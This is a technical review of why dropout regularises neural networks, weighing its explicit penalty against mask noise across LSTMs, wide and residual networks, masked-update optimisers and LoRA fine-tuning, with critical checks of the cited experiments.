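Wei and colleagues write that their formulas can replace dropout in both LSTMs and Transformers, but they tested only the penalty formula in the Transformer. They trained Transformer-XL, a Transformer designed for long texts, at q = 0.9 on the about 103 million tokens of WikiText-103. Perplexity was 24.12 with the penalty formula, 23.39 with dropout and 29.45 with no regularisation.

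They also averaged over masks in this model and in a QRNN, a faster relative of the LSTM:

| Masks per example | Transformer-XL, full data | Transformer-XL, a fifth of the data | QRNN, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.39 | 46.05 | 34.24 |
| 2 | 23.13 | 46.07 | 33.35 |
| 4 | 23.14 | 47.40 | 32.74 |

Removing noise helped slightly on the full dataset. It hurt on a fifth of the data, but only at k = 4. Wei and colleagues conclude that dataset size, not architecture, determines whether the noise helps. The two Transformer-XL columns support this because they share an architecture. The contrast with the smaller LSTMs is weaker evidence because the architecture and dropout rate changed as well.

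### A modified loss with a learning-rate term

Zhang and Xu approached the noise by looking for a smooth path that stays close to a dropout run. Their starting point is a known correction for ordinary gradient descent. If one follows the gradient flow on a function F for a time η, the weights move to

w − η∇F + (η²/2)∇²F∇F + …,

where ∇²F is the matrix of second derivatives, also called the Hessian. A gradient descent step with learning rate η stops after the second term. Following the flow on F + (η/4)‖∇F‖² instead cancels the third term, so this flow stays closer to the actual steps. Gradient descent thus behaves as if it slightly penalised large gradients. In networks trained without dropout, Rudoler and colleagues found that a stronger penalty of this kind went with smaller gradients and higher test accuracy.

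Zhang and Xu applied the correction to the loss under one mask and then averaged over masks, which gives the modified loss

L(w) + R(w) + (η/4) E‖∇L(w, m)‖².

They take L to be half the mean squared error of a network with one output and dropout on the last hidden layer. The penalty R is then exact. Only the last term depends on the learning rate, and it contains the mask noise, because

E‖∇L(w, m)‖² = ‖∇L̄(w)‖² + E‖ξ(w, m)‖².

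The modified loss therefore penalises weights at which the mask noise is large. But the final averaging step is questionable when every step has a fresh, independent mask, as a calculation for the one-weight example shows. Starting from w = 2 with η = 0.01, these are the weights after ten steps or the equivalent time:

| Path | Weight |
|---|---|
| Mean of real dropout runs | 1.6648 |
| Flow on L̄ | 1.6703 |
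| Flow on L̄ + (η/4)‖∇L̄‖² | 1.6650 |
| Flow on L̄ + (η/4)E‖∇L(w, m)‖² | 1.6597 |

Zhang and Xu's term overcorrects, leaving the flow almost as far from the true mean as it is with no correction. The mean of one dropout step is exactly −η∇L̄, however large the noise is, so the noise should not appear in the correction. Noise can still shift the mean path over several steps, but only if the gradient is nonlinear in the weights.

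### A random equation for the whole run

A later analysis by some of the same researchers treats the noise separately. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm*, study networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and the squared loss. They replace the run with the stochastic differential equation

dW = −∇L̄(W) dt + √η Σ(W)^½ dB.

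Here B is Brownian motion and Σ(w) is the covariance of the mask noise at weights w. The first term moves the weights in the direction that lowers the expected dropout loss, and the second moves them randomly. Time t is the learning rate η times the number of steps, so a fixed time span T covers T/η steps.

The theorem compares averages over many runs because an individual training run and an individual solution of the equation have different noise. For any sufficiently smooth and bounded function of the weights, the average under the equation differs from the average over real runs by at most a constant times η, at every step up to time T. Adding (η/4)‖∇L̄‖² to the expected dropout loss in the equation's first term reduces this bound to a constant times η². These results assume that the weights do not become too large on average before time T. The constants may depend on T, so the theorem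 does not cover runs of unlimited length.

The first of these error bounds does not show that the noise term is needed. The term's variance is proportional to η, so removing it also changes the averages by an amount proportional to η. Over a fixed time span and with a small learning rate, gradient flow on the expected dropout loss is therefore accurate to the same order. A rough extension of this argument suggests that mask noise would substantially change the average result only over a time span of order 1/η, or about 1/η² steps.

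All of these accounts still use expectations. Zhang and Xu average the squared gradient over masks, and Zhang and colleagues average the products of noise components to obtain a covariance. The restored noise in the LSTM experiment also matches only the covariance. The equation describes random runs but replaces the sequence of masks with normally distributed noise.

### The penalty alone on small image datasets

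Zhang and Xu's modified loss predicts that the penalty alone should reproduce dropout if the learning rate is small. They tested this on the first 1,000 MNIST images, using a network with 1,000 hidden units and a learning rate of 0.005. Dropout and training on L + R without masks both reached a test accuracy of over 88 per cent, compared with 79 per cent with neither. At each dropout rate they tried, the two methods also ended with almost the same values of L and R, which is stronger evidence than similar accuracy alone.

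They then added or subtracted each term at learning rates of 0.005 and 0.05. Subtracting the gradient-norm term from the dropout loss hardly changed the accuracy. Subtracting the penalty R from the dropout loss leaves the mask noise in place, so it comes closest to testing the noise by itself. The resulting networks were only slightly better than those trained without dropout. Adding the gradient-norm term to the ordinary loss brought a similarly small gain.

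In another experiment, Zhang and Xu tested for the gradient-norm term directly, using a nine-layer convolutional network and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained some networks with dropout at various learning rates, and others with dropout at a fixed learning rate of 0.005 and (λ/4)‖∇L(w, m)‖² added to the loss. If the theory is right, λ should have the same effect as the learning rate. Accuracy peaked at similar values of λ and the learning rate, and the ratio of the loss to the squared gradient norm was also similar. But the added term includes both ‖∇L̄‖² and the noise, so the match does not show that the noise part acts as predicted.

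### Aligned weights

Zhang and Xu also found that dropout makes the incoming weights of different hidden units point in the same few directions, which they call condensation. Such a network is equivalent to a much narrower one and may therefore generalise better.

The penalty can explain this without any noise. Suppose two hidden units must together produce the correct outputs. The vectors o₁ and o₂ contain their contributions to the outputs on the training examples, so o₁ + o₂ must equal the target vector o. The penalty is proportional to ‖o₁‖² + ‖o₂‖², which is smallest when o₁ = o₂ = o/2. Both units then respond to the examples in the same proportions, which in Zhang and Xu's ReLU example requires their incoming weights to be parallel.

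They prove a related result for ReLU networks with a one-dimensional input, one hidden layer and an added linear term. If such a network fits the data exactly but switches between curving upwards and curving downwards more often than the fit requires, some tiny change to its weights lowers R and keeps the fit exact.

Experiments agree with this explanation. Zhang and Xu trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on the ordinary loss for 200,000 steps, then switched to either dropout or L + R. Both moved the weights to a condensed solution. Random batches of two examples did not produce clear alignment, so not every kind of training noise has this effect. In another test, a network with 1,000 hidden units had to learn the output of a network with two hidden units and six free parameters. The larger network generalised well from more than six examples when trained with dropout, but badly without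 it.

### Flat minima

A minimum is flat if the loss rises only slowly as the weights move away from it. Many researchers think that training noise favours flat minima and that these generalise better. The basic argument is that noise scatters the weights around a minimum, which raises the average loss by about ½ tr(HC), where C is the covariance of the scatter, H is the Hessian of the loss, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Sharp minima have a large H, so the same scatter raises the average loss more there.

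Much of the evidence concerns the noise from small batches. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) summarises work in which smaller batches led to flatter minima. Studies reviewed in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) found a similar effect from noise added directly to the weights.

Zhang and Xu found that dropout also leads to flatter minima in four architectures. Accuracy rose in all four, from 98.1 to 98.7 per cent on MNIST and from 34.1 to 54.7 per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. But they attribute the flatness mainly to the penalty. They prove that if a ReLU network with one hidden layer has been trained to zero loss and then follows the flow on L + R, the trace of the Hessian initially falls, provided the gradient of R is not zero. On MNIST, adding R to the loss gave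 flatter minima than adding the gradient-norm term. A flat minimum after dropout training is therefore not evidence that the mask noise caused it.

The argument that the noise regularises by itself depends on the noise's direction. Zhang and colleagues found that mask noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply, so it should push weights out of sharp minima more effectively than noise spread evenly over all directions. They trained an MNIST network on full batches, which removes the noise from sampling examples, and measured the alignment as tr(HΣ) for 2,500 of the weights. Throughout training, it was much larger than for evenly spread noise with the same total variance. At the end of training, they found a similar alignment in a convolutional network and a Transformer.

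These measurements establish a correlation. Showing that the alignment causes flatness would require comparing training runs with aligned noise to runs with evenly spread noise. The theoretical explanation is also only approximate. Zhang and colleagues derive similar formulas for H and Σ. There is no mask noise at q = 1, so Σ should be zero there, but their formula gives zero only if the training errors are zero. The formula can therefore be accurate only when the network fits the training data well.

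Flatness is also an imperfect measure, because multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant changes the Hessian but not the predictions. Zhang and Xu partly corrected for this when comparing architectures by scaling the distance moved to the size of the weights.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest. Zhang and Xu found that the penalty accounts for nearly all of dropout's benefit, while in the LSTMs it accounted for at least two-thirds. The results still differ on how much the noise adds. No experiment has isolated the reason for this difference, so the following explanations are conjectures.

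The learning rate is an obvious candidate explanation, because the effect of the noise should grow with it. Wei and colleagues used 30, whereas Zhang and Xu used at most 0.05 when comparing the two terms. But these values are not directly comparable, because the effect of a learning rate depends on the curvature of the loss, and the LSTM runs also used clipping. Repeating the mask-averaging experiment at several learning rates without clipping would help test this explanation.

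Batch size may matter just as much. Zhang and Xu computed each MNIST gradient on all 1,000 images. If every image had its own mask, most of the mask noise cancelled within a single step, which may be why the experiment found little effect of noise. Wei and colleagues used batches of only 20 on the Penn Treebank and 40 on WikiText-2.

The models and losses differ too. The LSTMs used cross-entropy loss and had masks on several layers and on individual weights, whereas Zhang and Xu's theory covers squared loss and one masked layer. Wei and colleagues doubt that architecture matters, but they did not test a network with one hidden layer.

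Run length could also matter. If the estimate that the noise takes about 1/η² steps to have an effect is roughly right, a small learning rate delays the noise's effect far more than the penalty's, which takes only about 1/η steps. A run could then end after the penalty has acted but before the noise has had much effect, and in a short fine-tuning run the noise might do harm. Neither group varied the run length to test this.

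*Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets* (Maass and Chizat, 2026) adds evidence without repeating the mask-averaging experiment. It compares dropout with random gradient masking, which adds noise to the updates but has no dropout penalty, in residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. When these networks were trained to tell the digits 4 and 7 apart, the two methods had nearly the same test loss, and both differed from training without masks. Random masking can therefore affect training even without a penalty, although Maass and Chizat leave open why it improves test performance.

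## Does the penalty survive in wide and deep networks at practical learning rates?

In very wide networks with a fixed keep probability, the dropout penalty becomes negligible over any fixed number of steps. Dropout then behaves like random gradient masking, which computes the gradient on the full network and updates only a random subset of units. In a network of finite width, a small penalty remains and can add up over a long training run.

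### A network whose output is an average

Chizat and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of r units, trained on the squared loss with one mask per step for the whole dataset. They use mean-field scaling, in which the output is the average of the units' contributions instead of their sum:

f = (1/r) Σⱼ φⱼ.

The vector φⱼ holds unit j's contribution, which is its output times its outgoing weight, on each training example. Each unit has 1/r of the influence on the output, so its gradient is also proportional to 1/r. Chizat and colleagues multiply the gradient by ηr to keep the units moving at the same speed at every width. From here on, η means the base learning rate in this product.

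Two quantities determine what dropout does as the width grows:

- η/q is the learning rate of a unit that stays on, because its multiplier is 1/q. It is also the average training time between two updates of the same unit, if each step counts as a time η.
- 1/(rq) is one divided by the expected number of units that stay on.

With 4,000 units, q = 0.5 and η = 0.25, the first is 0.5 and the second is 1/2,000.

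The second quantity controls the penalty. If the loss is half the squared error, the variance formula for the last hidden layer gives

R = (κ/2r) × (average of ‖φⱼ‖² over the units), where κ = 1/q − 1.

When q is small, κ/r is approximately 1/(rq). At a fixed q, the penalty therefore falls as 1/r, as it did in matrix factorisation. Cavazza and colleagues proposed a remedy for matrix factorisation that amounts to holding 1/(rq) roughly constant.

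### Five limits

Chizat and colleagues work out what happens as r goes to infinity, for every way η and q can change with r. They exclude two degenerate cases, which leaves five. In one of the excluded cases, η/q goes to infinity. In the other, rq goes to zero, so almost every mask switches off the whole layer.

| Base learning rate η | Keep probability q | What remains of dropout |
|---|---|---|
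| Fixed | Fixed | Random masking of updates |
| Shrinks in proportion to q | Shrinks more slowly than 1/r | Random masking, in continuous time |
| Shrinks faster than q | Fixed, or shrinks more slowly than 1/r | Nothing |
| Shrinks faster than 1/r | Shrinks like 1/r | The penalty |
| Shrinks like 1/r | Shrinks like 1/r | Penalty, random masking and propagation noise |

The first case is closest to practice. At each step, a unit stays where it is with probability 1 − q, and otherwise takes a gradient step on the ordinary loss at learning rate η/q. In the second case, a unit waits for a random time with mean η/q and then jumps. In both cases, individual units move randomly but the network's function changes deterministically, because the randomness averages out over infinitely many units.

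In the third case, the width removes the penalty and the small learning rate removes the noise. A small learning rate is therefore not enough for the expected dropout loss to differ from the ordinary loss. The keep probability must also be so low that only a limited number of units stay on, however wide the layer is. For example, with 4,000 units and 1/(rq) = 1, one unit stays on per step on average. The learning rate then has to be of order 1/r, because otherwise η/q would go to infinity. Chizat and colleagues consider such learning rates impractical because training would be very slow.

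In the fourth case, they prove that dropout follows the same path as training without masks on the ordinary loss plus the penalty. Anyone who wants the penalty can therefore add it directly to the loss and train at a normal learning rate. They derive the fifth case only informally and leave its proof open.

### Splitting one update into parts

A training step has a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Dropout uses the same mask in both. Let Jⱼ contain the slopes of φⱼ with respect to the weights wⱼ of unit j. The step changes wⱼ by

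−η mⱼ Jⱼᵀ((1/r) Σₖ mₖφₖ − y).

The multiplier mⱼ in front comes from the backward pass, and the mₖ inside the sum come from the forward pass. To separate their effects, let m̃ be a copy of the mask with only unit j's multiplier resampled. The change then splits into four parts, where e = f − y is the error of the full network.

| Part | Change in wⱼ | Size relative to η |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | −η Jⱼᵀe | 1 |
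| Random masking | −η(mⱼ − 1)Jⱼᵀe | √κ |
| Propagation noise | −η mⱼJⱼᵀ(1/r) Σₖ(m̃ₖ − 1)φₖ | √(κ/(rq)) |
| Penalty | −η mⱼ(mⱼ − m̃ⱼ)Jⱼᵀφⱼ/r | κ/r on average |

The formula that Chizat and colleagues print omits a small term with mean zero. The sizes in the table assume that errors, contributions and slopes are all about 1. The table shows why only the effect of random masking remains in wide networks at a fixed q. Propagation noise falls as 1/√r and the penalty as 1/r, but the effect of skipping a unit's update does not depend on the width. Mask noise therefore comes mainly from propagation and skipped updates, and the mask-averaging experiments of Wei and colleagues reduced both at once.

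The penalty exists because the forward and backward passes share a dropout mask. Unit j's multiplier is therefore the same in both passes, and the product of the two has mean 1/q, whereas it would have mean 1 if the multipliers were independent. The difference, κ = 1/q − 1, is the factor in the penalty.

In the earlier example with one weight, the full model has no error at w = 2. Ordinary dropout with q = 0.5 gives a gradient of 8 or 0 there, with a mean of 4. With independent masks in the forward and backward passes, the four equally likely gradients are 8, −8, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0 and the penalty is gone. Random gradient masking always gives 0, because it masks a gradient that is already zero. Simplified dropout in linear regression is the same operation and also has no penalty.

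### Testing the parts on MNIST

Chizat and colleagues tested the parts by training a ReLU network with 4,000 hidden units to tell the digits 4 and 7 apart. They used the logistic loss, batches of 64, a base learning rate of 0.25 and dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.4. Each run had 40,000 steps, and they repeated each setting ten times. Besides training without dropout, they compared four variants:

| Variant | Forward pass | Backward pass |
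|---|---|---|
| Propagation noise alone | Masked | Not masked |
| Random gradient masking | Not masked | Masked |
| Both, without the penalty | Masked | Masked independently |
| Ordinary dropout | Masked | Same mask |

Random gradient masking did almost as well as ordinary dropout. Adding independent masks in the forward pass did not help and sometimes made the test loss worse. Early in training, the curves for ordinary dropout, random gradient masking and independent masks coincided, and all three were ahead of training without dropout. Chizat and colleagues conclude that random masking alone accounts for this early speed-up.

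Ordinary dropout differs from the variant with independent masks only in the penalty, so its better final result is evidence that the penalty still had an effect in a network with 4,000 units. This does not contradict the limit theorem, which does not specify how wide a network must be for the limit to apply to a run of 40,000 steps.

### A small penalty in a long run

The equivalence theorem applies to a fixed number of training steps as the width goes to infinity. If dropout and random gradient masking start from the same weights and use the same masks, the expected distance between their weights goes to zero for any fixed number of units. The proof bounds the error at each step and allows these errors to grow by a factor of 1 + 2Cη/q per step, where C depends on how quickly the gradients can change. If this factor is 1.1, the bound grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. The theorem may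 therefore guarantee nothing about a long run unless the network is enormously wide.

A rough estimate, which is not a published theorem, gives the time that the penalty needs. In k steps it moves a unit's weights by about ηkκ/r, if contributions and slopes are about 1 and nothing pushes back. This becomes substantial after about

k ≈ r/(ηκ)

steps. In the MNIST experiment with a dropout rate of 0.3, that would be about 37,000 steps for the squared loss. The logistic loss has at most a quarter of that curvature, so the figure rises to about 150,000 or more. By this estimate, the penalty had up to about a quarter of the time it needed, which fits a small but visible effect.

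Propagation noise also accumulates, but only as the square root of the number of steps. By the same kind of estimate, the penalty exceeds it after about r/(1 − q) steps, or about 13,000 in this experiment.

The penalty matters most once the network fits the training data. The ordinary gradient is then close to zero, so randomly masking it has little effect and the weights stop moving. Under dropout, the thinned networks still make errors, so the penalty keeps moving the weights in the same direction. Similarly, in the linear networks of Senen-Cerda and Sanders, the penalty kept rearranging the hidden units long after the predictions had settled. The penalty disappears if the width goes to infinity before the run length, but it can determine where the weights end up if the run length goes to infinity first, as in the convergence theorem for fixed networks.

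In a second experiment, Chizat and colleagues measured how far the weights diverge between the methods. They trained networks with 200 to 5,000 hidden units for 1,000 steps to imitate a network with 15 units, using 500 training examples, a base learning rate of 0.5 and a dropout rate of 0.3. The weights under dropout stayed closer to those under random gradient masking than to those trained without masks, especially in wide networks and early in training. The similarity declined later, which they attribute to the networks' finite width.

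This drift supports the emphasis on the time horizon but is weak evidence that the penalty itself accumulates. With 5,000 units, the estimated effect after 1,000 steps is about 0.04 for the penalty and 0.17 for propagation noise, so most of the drift was probably noise. With 200 units, both estimates are close to 1. Averaging the difference between dropout and independent masks over many long runs would separate the penalty from the noise, which would cancel.

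### Residual networks

Maass and Chizat extend the equivalence to residual networks. Let L now be the number of layers and r the number of units in each layer. If h is the signal passed between layers, layer ℓ computes

hℓ = hℓ₋₁ + (1/(Lr)) Σⱼ mⱼ,ℓ φ(wⱼ,ℓ, hℓ₋₁).

The factor 1/(Lr) replaces the earlier 1/r. Each unit adds very little, so the noise from the masks averages out over depth as well as width. As both grow, the signal approaches a smooth deterministic curve through the layers, described by an ordinary differential equation. In this limit, the masks affect only the weight updates.

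The main theorem bounds the largest difference between dropout and random gradient masking in any weight, forward signal or backward signal during the first k steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

c(1/L + b(1 + √ln(kn/δ))/√(Lr)),

provided that this bound is small enough. Here n is the number of training examples and b depends on which units share a multiplier. The constant c depends on ηk, among other things, so this theorem too covers a limited training time.

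| Sharing of multipliers | b | Second term falls as |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in ordinary dropout | 1 | 1/√(Lr) |
| All units in a layer | √r | 1/√L |
| The same unit position in every layer | √(L ln L) | √(ln L/r) |

Sharing one multiplier across a whole layer gives stochastic depth, which switches off entire layers. It has only L independent multipliers per step, so extra width does not help. When multipliers are shared across layers instead, only extra width helps. If depth and width both grow, and depth does not grow too quickly relative to width, all three variants of dropout and their masking counterparts produce the same outputs in the limit.

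The 1/L term is probably a by-product of the proof, which compares both methods with a network of continuous depth. In networks with one hidden layer, width alone is enough for the equivalence.

Maass and Chizat checked these rates on the same two MNIST digits, using q = 0.5, a base learning rate of 0.4 and networks with 8 to 1,024 layers and 8 to 1,024 units per layer. They measured the difference between the forward signals after 50 steps. With independent masks, this difference fell as 1/√(Lr), as predicted. With stochastic depth it fell as 1/√L and stopped shrinking with width, and with masks shared across layers it fell as 1/√r and stopped shrinking with depth.

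Their runs lasted only 200 steps. If the penalty accumulates as it does with one hidden layer, the largest network would need about 2.6 million steps at this learning rate before the penalty became substantial. The experiment therefore confirms the rates over a short time, but the penalty could still have an effect later in training.

### Where the equivalence fails

Masks on the first and last layers, called the embedding layers, are an exception. The first layer turns the input into the signal h, and the last turns the final h into the output. Noise from their masks does not average out, however many residual layers lie between them. Maass and Chizat note that practitioners do apply dropout to the embedding layers. In that case, dropout approaches a mixed method that keeps the embedding masks in the forward pass and masks only the updates in the layers between them.

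Whether dropout is equivalent to random gradient masking also depends on how the network is scaled. In the neural tangent kernel regime, an extreme form of the lazy training described earlier, each of r units contributes about 1/√r to the output instead of 1/r. The contributions have random signs, so their sum is still about 1. Dropout adds a variance of about κ · r · (1/√r)² = κ, which does not shrink with width. It therefore makes the output random at the first step, which random gradient masking does not, so the two cannot be equivalent. Maass and Chizat do extend their theorem to milder forms of lazy training, in which the contributions are larger than 1/(Lr) but well below 1/√(Lr).

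This exception may explain an apparent conflict with Zhang and Xu, who reproduced dropout almost exactly using only the penalty in a network with 1,000 hidden units. The penalty can be large at that width if the contributions are closer to 1/√r than to 1/r. Common initialisation schemes also start the contributions close to 1/√r, so the mean-field result may not apply to all wide networks in use.

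The dimension D of the signal h, which usually grows with r, can also weaken the bound. For layers built from ordinary two-layer blocks, Maass and Chizat sketch a bound, without a complete proof, whose second term is multiplied by roughly √D. If D = r, this term falls only as 1/√L for independent masks. For stochastic depth it becomes √(D/L), which is about 11 for 32 layers and D = 4,096, too large for the bound to be useful.

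The theorems also don't cover most ordinary networks. Chizat and colleagues assume that each unit's contribution is bounded and smooth, which rules out a standard ReLU unit with unrestricted weights. Maass and Chizat assume that φ and its slopes change at a limited rate everywhere, but a standard block multiplies incoming and outgoing weights together, so its slopes can become arbitrarily large. Both groups expect that longer proofs could relax these assumptions, and both ran experiments on networks that violate them.

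### Masking updates in language models

If random masking is the part of dropout that matters in large networks, it should help even without masks in the forward pass. In *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers*, Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch with a method that masks weight updates instead. Their method modifies RMSProp, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. At every step, it skips the update of each block of weights with probability one half and doubles the remaining updates. The running estimates still use every gradient.

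Joo and colleagues trained a Llama Transformer with 130 million weights on the large web-text dataset C4. RMSProp alone reached a perplexity of 22.64. They also tested damping, which multiplies each update by a factor that is larger when the current gradient agrees with the recent average gradient.

| Method | Applied to single weights | Applied to whole blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 21.73 | 21.81 |
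| Damping | 21.97 | 21.92 |
| Random masking and damping | 21.58 | 21.65 |

Random masking alone therefore lowered perplexity by about 4 per cent, and damping lowered it slightly further. They call the combination Magma and tested it on models with up to a billion weights. Adding it to Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, lowered perplexity from 30.79 to 29.09 with 60 million weights and from 16.35 to 13.71, or 16 per cent, with a billion. Their abstract reports a reduction of over 19 per cent because it compares Magma on RMSProp, at 13.19, with plain Adam.

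The large gains are not evidence for random masking alone, because Magma also shortens the average step. Its damping factor lies between about 0.38 and 0.62, and it does not double the updates that survive masking, so its average step is only about a quarter as long as the optimiser's own. Joo and colleagues chose the best of five learning rates for each method, but neighbouring rates differed by up to a factor of five, so some of the gain may come from a better step size. The 130-million-weight comparison is cleaner because random masking leaves the average update unchanged.

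A later version of *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in LLM Training* compares each masked optimiser with the same optimiser unmasked. Magma improved results in 14 of 16 cases for ordinary Transformers, across optimisers including Adam, Lion, Muon and SOAP.

None of these experiments includes dropout, so they do not test whether dropout and random masking are equivalent. They also mask blocks or single weights instead of hidden units. C4 is so large that the runs probably never repeated a text, so the gains more likely come from better optimisation than from less overfitting.

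### Why would masking updates help?

The usual explanations for dropout do not apply to random gradient masking. Masking adds no penalty, and it cannot prevent co-adaptation because the forward pass always includes every unit.

Chizat and colleagues propose that masking allows longer steps. In a very wide network, to second order, a masked step lowers the loss if

η(B + C/q) ≤ A.

Here A comes from the slope of the loss, B from the curvature caused by the combined change in the output, and C from the curvature of the individual units' contributions. Without masking, C/q becomes C. Experiments suggest that B usually has a much larger magnitude than C. If C is B/50, for example, masking at q = 0.5 lowers the largest safe η by only about 2 per cent, while the units that move take steps twice as long. Maass and Chizat expect the same in residual networks, but call this far from a full answer.

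Joo and colleagues start from a similar expansion. Let Δ_b be the full update of block b and H_bb the matrix of second derivatives of the loss within that block. Masking leaves the average update unchanged but multiplies its average square by 1/q. The expected loss after a masked step is therefore higher than after a full step by about

(κ/2) Σ_b Δ_bᵀH_bbΔ_b.

They interpret this term as a regulariser that steers training away from directions in which the loss curves steeply. But the optimiser computes Δ_b without using this term, so the formula by itself describes a drawback of masking. Any benefit would have to come from how the extra noise changes the training path over many steps, which the formula does not cover.

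The two explanations also conflict. The extra κC in the first is the same kind of curvature penalty as in the second, but Chizat and colleagues need it to stay small when steps are long, whereas Joo and colleagues need it to be large enough to influence training. The perplexities do not resolve this conflict. Masking single weights involves only the diagonal entries of H_bb, while masking whole blocks involves all of them, yet the results were almost the same. Joo and colleagues suggest that RMSProp cannot make much use of the off-diagonal entries because it rescales each weight separately.

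Random masking does not always help, either. In the experiment with the 15-unit target network, it performed about as well as training without masks, and both did better than dropout. Magma did not improve a convolutional residual network on CIFAR-10, which Joo and colleagues attribute to the different curvature of Transformers. They also found that masking became unstable at a learning rate of 0.001 when the running estimates skipped the masked gradients, so its success depends on the optimiser as well as the masks. No one has yet proved that random gradient masking lowers the error on new data.

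## Does dropout regularise a short fine-tuning run?

Dropout can reduce overfitting in fine-tuning runs that go through the data many times. In runs of one to three passes, its effect on accuracy is usually small and can be positive or negative. Huang and Balestriero (2024), in *ALLoRA*, argue that dropout cannot regularise a short run, because the dropout penalty exists only as an average over masks and fine-tuning has too few steps to approximate that average. Their experiments partly support this conclusion, but their mathematical argument does not prove it.

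### What LoRA trains

Updating every weight of a large language model takes a lot of memory. LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, therefore freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices. For a row vector x of inputs, the layer's output becomes

xW + (α/r)xAB.

A has one row per input and r columns, and B has r rows and one column per output. The rank r is usually between 8 and 128, and α/r is a constant scaling factor, set to 1 from here on. At rank 32, LoRA trains about 56 million parameters for Llama 2 7B, equivalent to less than 1 per cent of the model's 6.7 billion weights.

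The added part, xAB, is a linear network whose single hidden layer, often called the bottleneck, has r units. Column j of A holds the incoming weights vⱼ of hidden unit j, and row j of B holds its outgoing weights uⱼ. The earlier results on linear networks therefore apply, with the rank r as the number of hidden units.

Standard LoRA code draws A at random and sets B to zero. The product AB is then zero, so fine-tuning starts exactly from the pretrained model. The gradient for each matrix is proportional to the other matrix, so if both started at zero, neither would change. With only B at zero, B changes at the first step and A at the second.

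### The expected LoRA loss and the bound

Huang and Balestriero analyse one linear layer with the squared loss and a mask on the bottleneck. Let Z = Y − XW contain the errors that the pretrained layer makes on the fine-tuning data. Under a mask, LoRA adds Σⱼ mᵢⱼ(xᵢ·vⱼ)uⱼ to the prediction for example i. With κ = 1/q − 1 as before, the variance formula for hidden units, summed over all examples, gives

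L̄ = ‖Z − XAB‖² + κ Σⱼ ‖Xvⱼ‖²‖uⱼ‖².

The second term is the dropout penalty, which again favours low rank when there are several outputs.

Huang and Balestriero object that results of this kind concern "expectations, i.e., infinite training time". To estimate how much time is needed, they consider drawing N masks at fixed weights and averaging the N losses. The variance of this average is the variance of a single loss divided by N, and a mean absolute error is never larger than the root mean square error. Therefore

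E|average of N losses − L̄| ≤ Std[L(m)]/√N.

They then treat N as the number of training steps. On several datasets, they find that the average of hundreds of draws is still a poor estimate of L̄, even at a dropout rate of 0.05. They conclude that dropout mostly adds noise during fine-tuning and regularises only after many steps.

### Loss values are not gradients

This upper bound proves that the average converges, and no upper bound could prove that it fails to. But the bound is reasonably tight. By the central limit theorem, the mean error approaches about 0.8 times the bound for large N, so the slow convergence in the plots is expected. The main difficulty is that a training run does not compute this average.

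The bound holds the weights fixed, but each training step draws new masks and then changes the weights. If A stays fixed, training B is linear regression on the features XA. As shown earlier, the mean of B over all possible runs then follows gradient descent on the expected dropout loss exactly, from the first step. The penalty is therefore part of the average update whenever its gradient is not zero, even before an average of losses would converge. A long run does not guarantee that the weights converge either, because they keep fluctuating at a constant learning rate.

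Like taking more steps, drawing a separate mask for each example in a batch reduces the noise. One step on a batch of 100 similar examples estimates the expected loss with about the same relative precision as 100 draws for a single example. Common LoRA code draws a separate mask for every token in a text, which reduces the noise further.

Training uses gradients, and the spread of the losses can be a poor guide to the spread of the gradients. For example, in a LoRA layer with one input equal to 1, one hidden unit, one output, v = 1, Z = 1 and q = 0.5, the loss is (1 − 2u)² or 1 with equal probability.

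| u | Ordinary gradient for u | Penalty gradient | Mask noise | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | ±2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.6 | 0.4 | ±1.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In this example, the bound is smallest where the choice of mask affects training most. At the starting point, u = 0, both masks give the same loss, so the bound is zero after a single draw, but the gradient is −4 under one mask and 0 under the other. At u = 0.5, the minimum of the expected dropout loss, the two losses differ most, but both masks give a zero gradient, so u stays there.

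Huang and Balestriero also measured gradients in small networks they trained with dropout on MNIST and CIFAR-10. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they computed the gradient of the second layer under many masks. The average standard deviation fell slightly during training, but the largest values rose. These measurements are better evidence about training than the loss estimates, although the networks did not use LoRA and the measurements do not show how much the noise affects the final result.

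### The first steps have noise but no penalty

The zero initialisation gives a better reason to doubt that dropout regularises the start of a run. Differentiating the penalty gives these gradients:

- for vⱼ: 2κ‖uⱼ‖²XᵀXvⱼ
- for uⱼ: 2κ‖Xvⱼ‖²uⱼ

When B = 0, every uⱼ is zero and both gradients vanish. The mask noise in the gradient for A vanishes too, but the noise in the gradient for uⱼ is

−2 Σᵢ (mᵢⱼ − 1)(xᵢ·vⱼ)Zᵢ,

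where Zᵢ is the error on example i. At the first step, dropout therefore adds noise and no penalty. The number of steps that the penalty needs to outweigh the noise, by the earlier estimate, is infinite at this point and falls as B grows.

Huang and Balestriero instead infer that dropout regularises B strongly from the outset and slows its escape from zero. They compare the factors that multiply vⱼ and uⱼ in the two gradients. At initialisation the factor for A is zero, while the factor for B, ‖Xvⱼ‖², is large. But that large factor multiplies uⱼ, which is zero at initialisation. The penalty pulls B back in proportion to how far it has already moved, so on average it limits how far B goes but doesn't affect the first step. The masks can still delay individual runs by chance.

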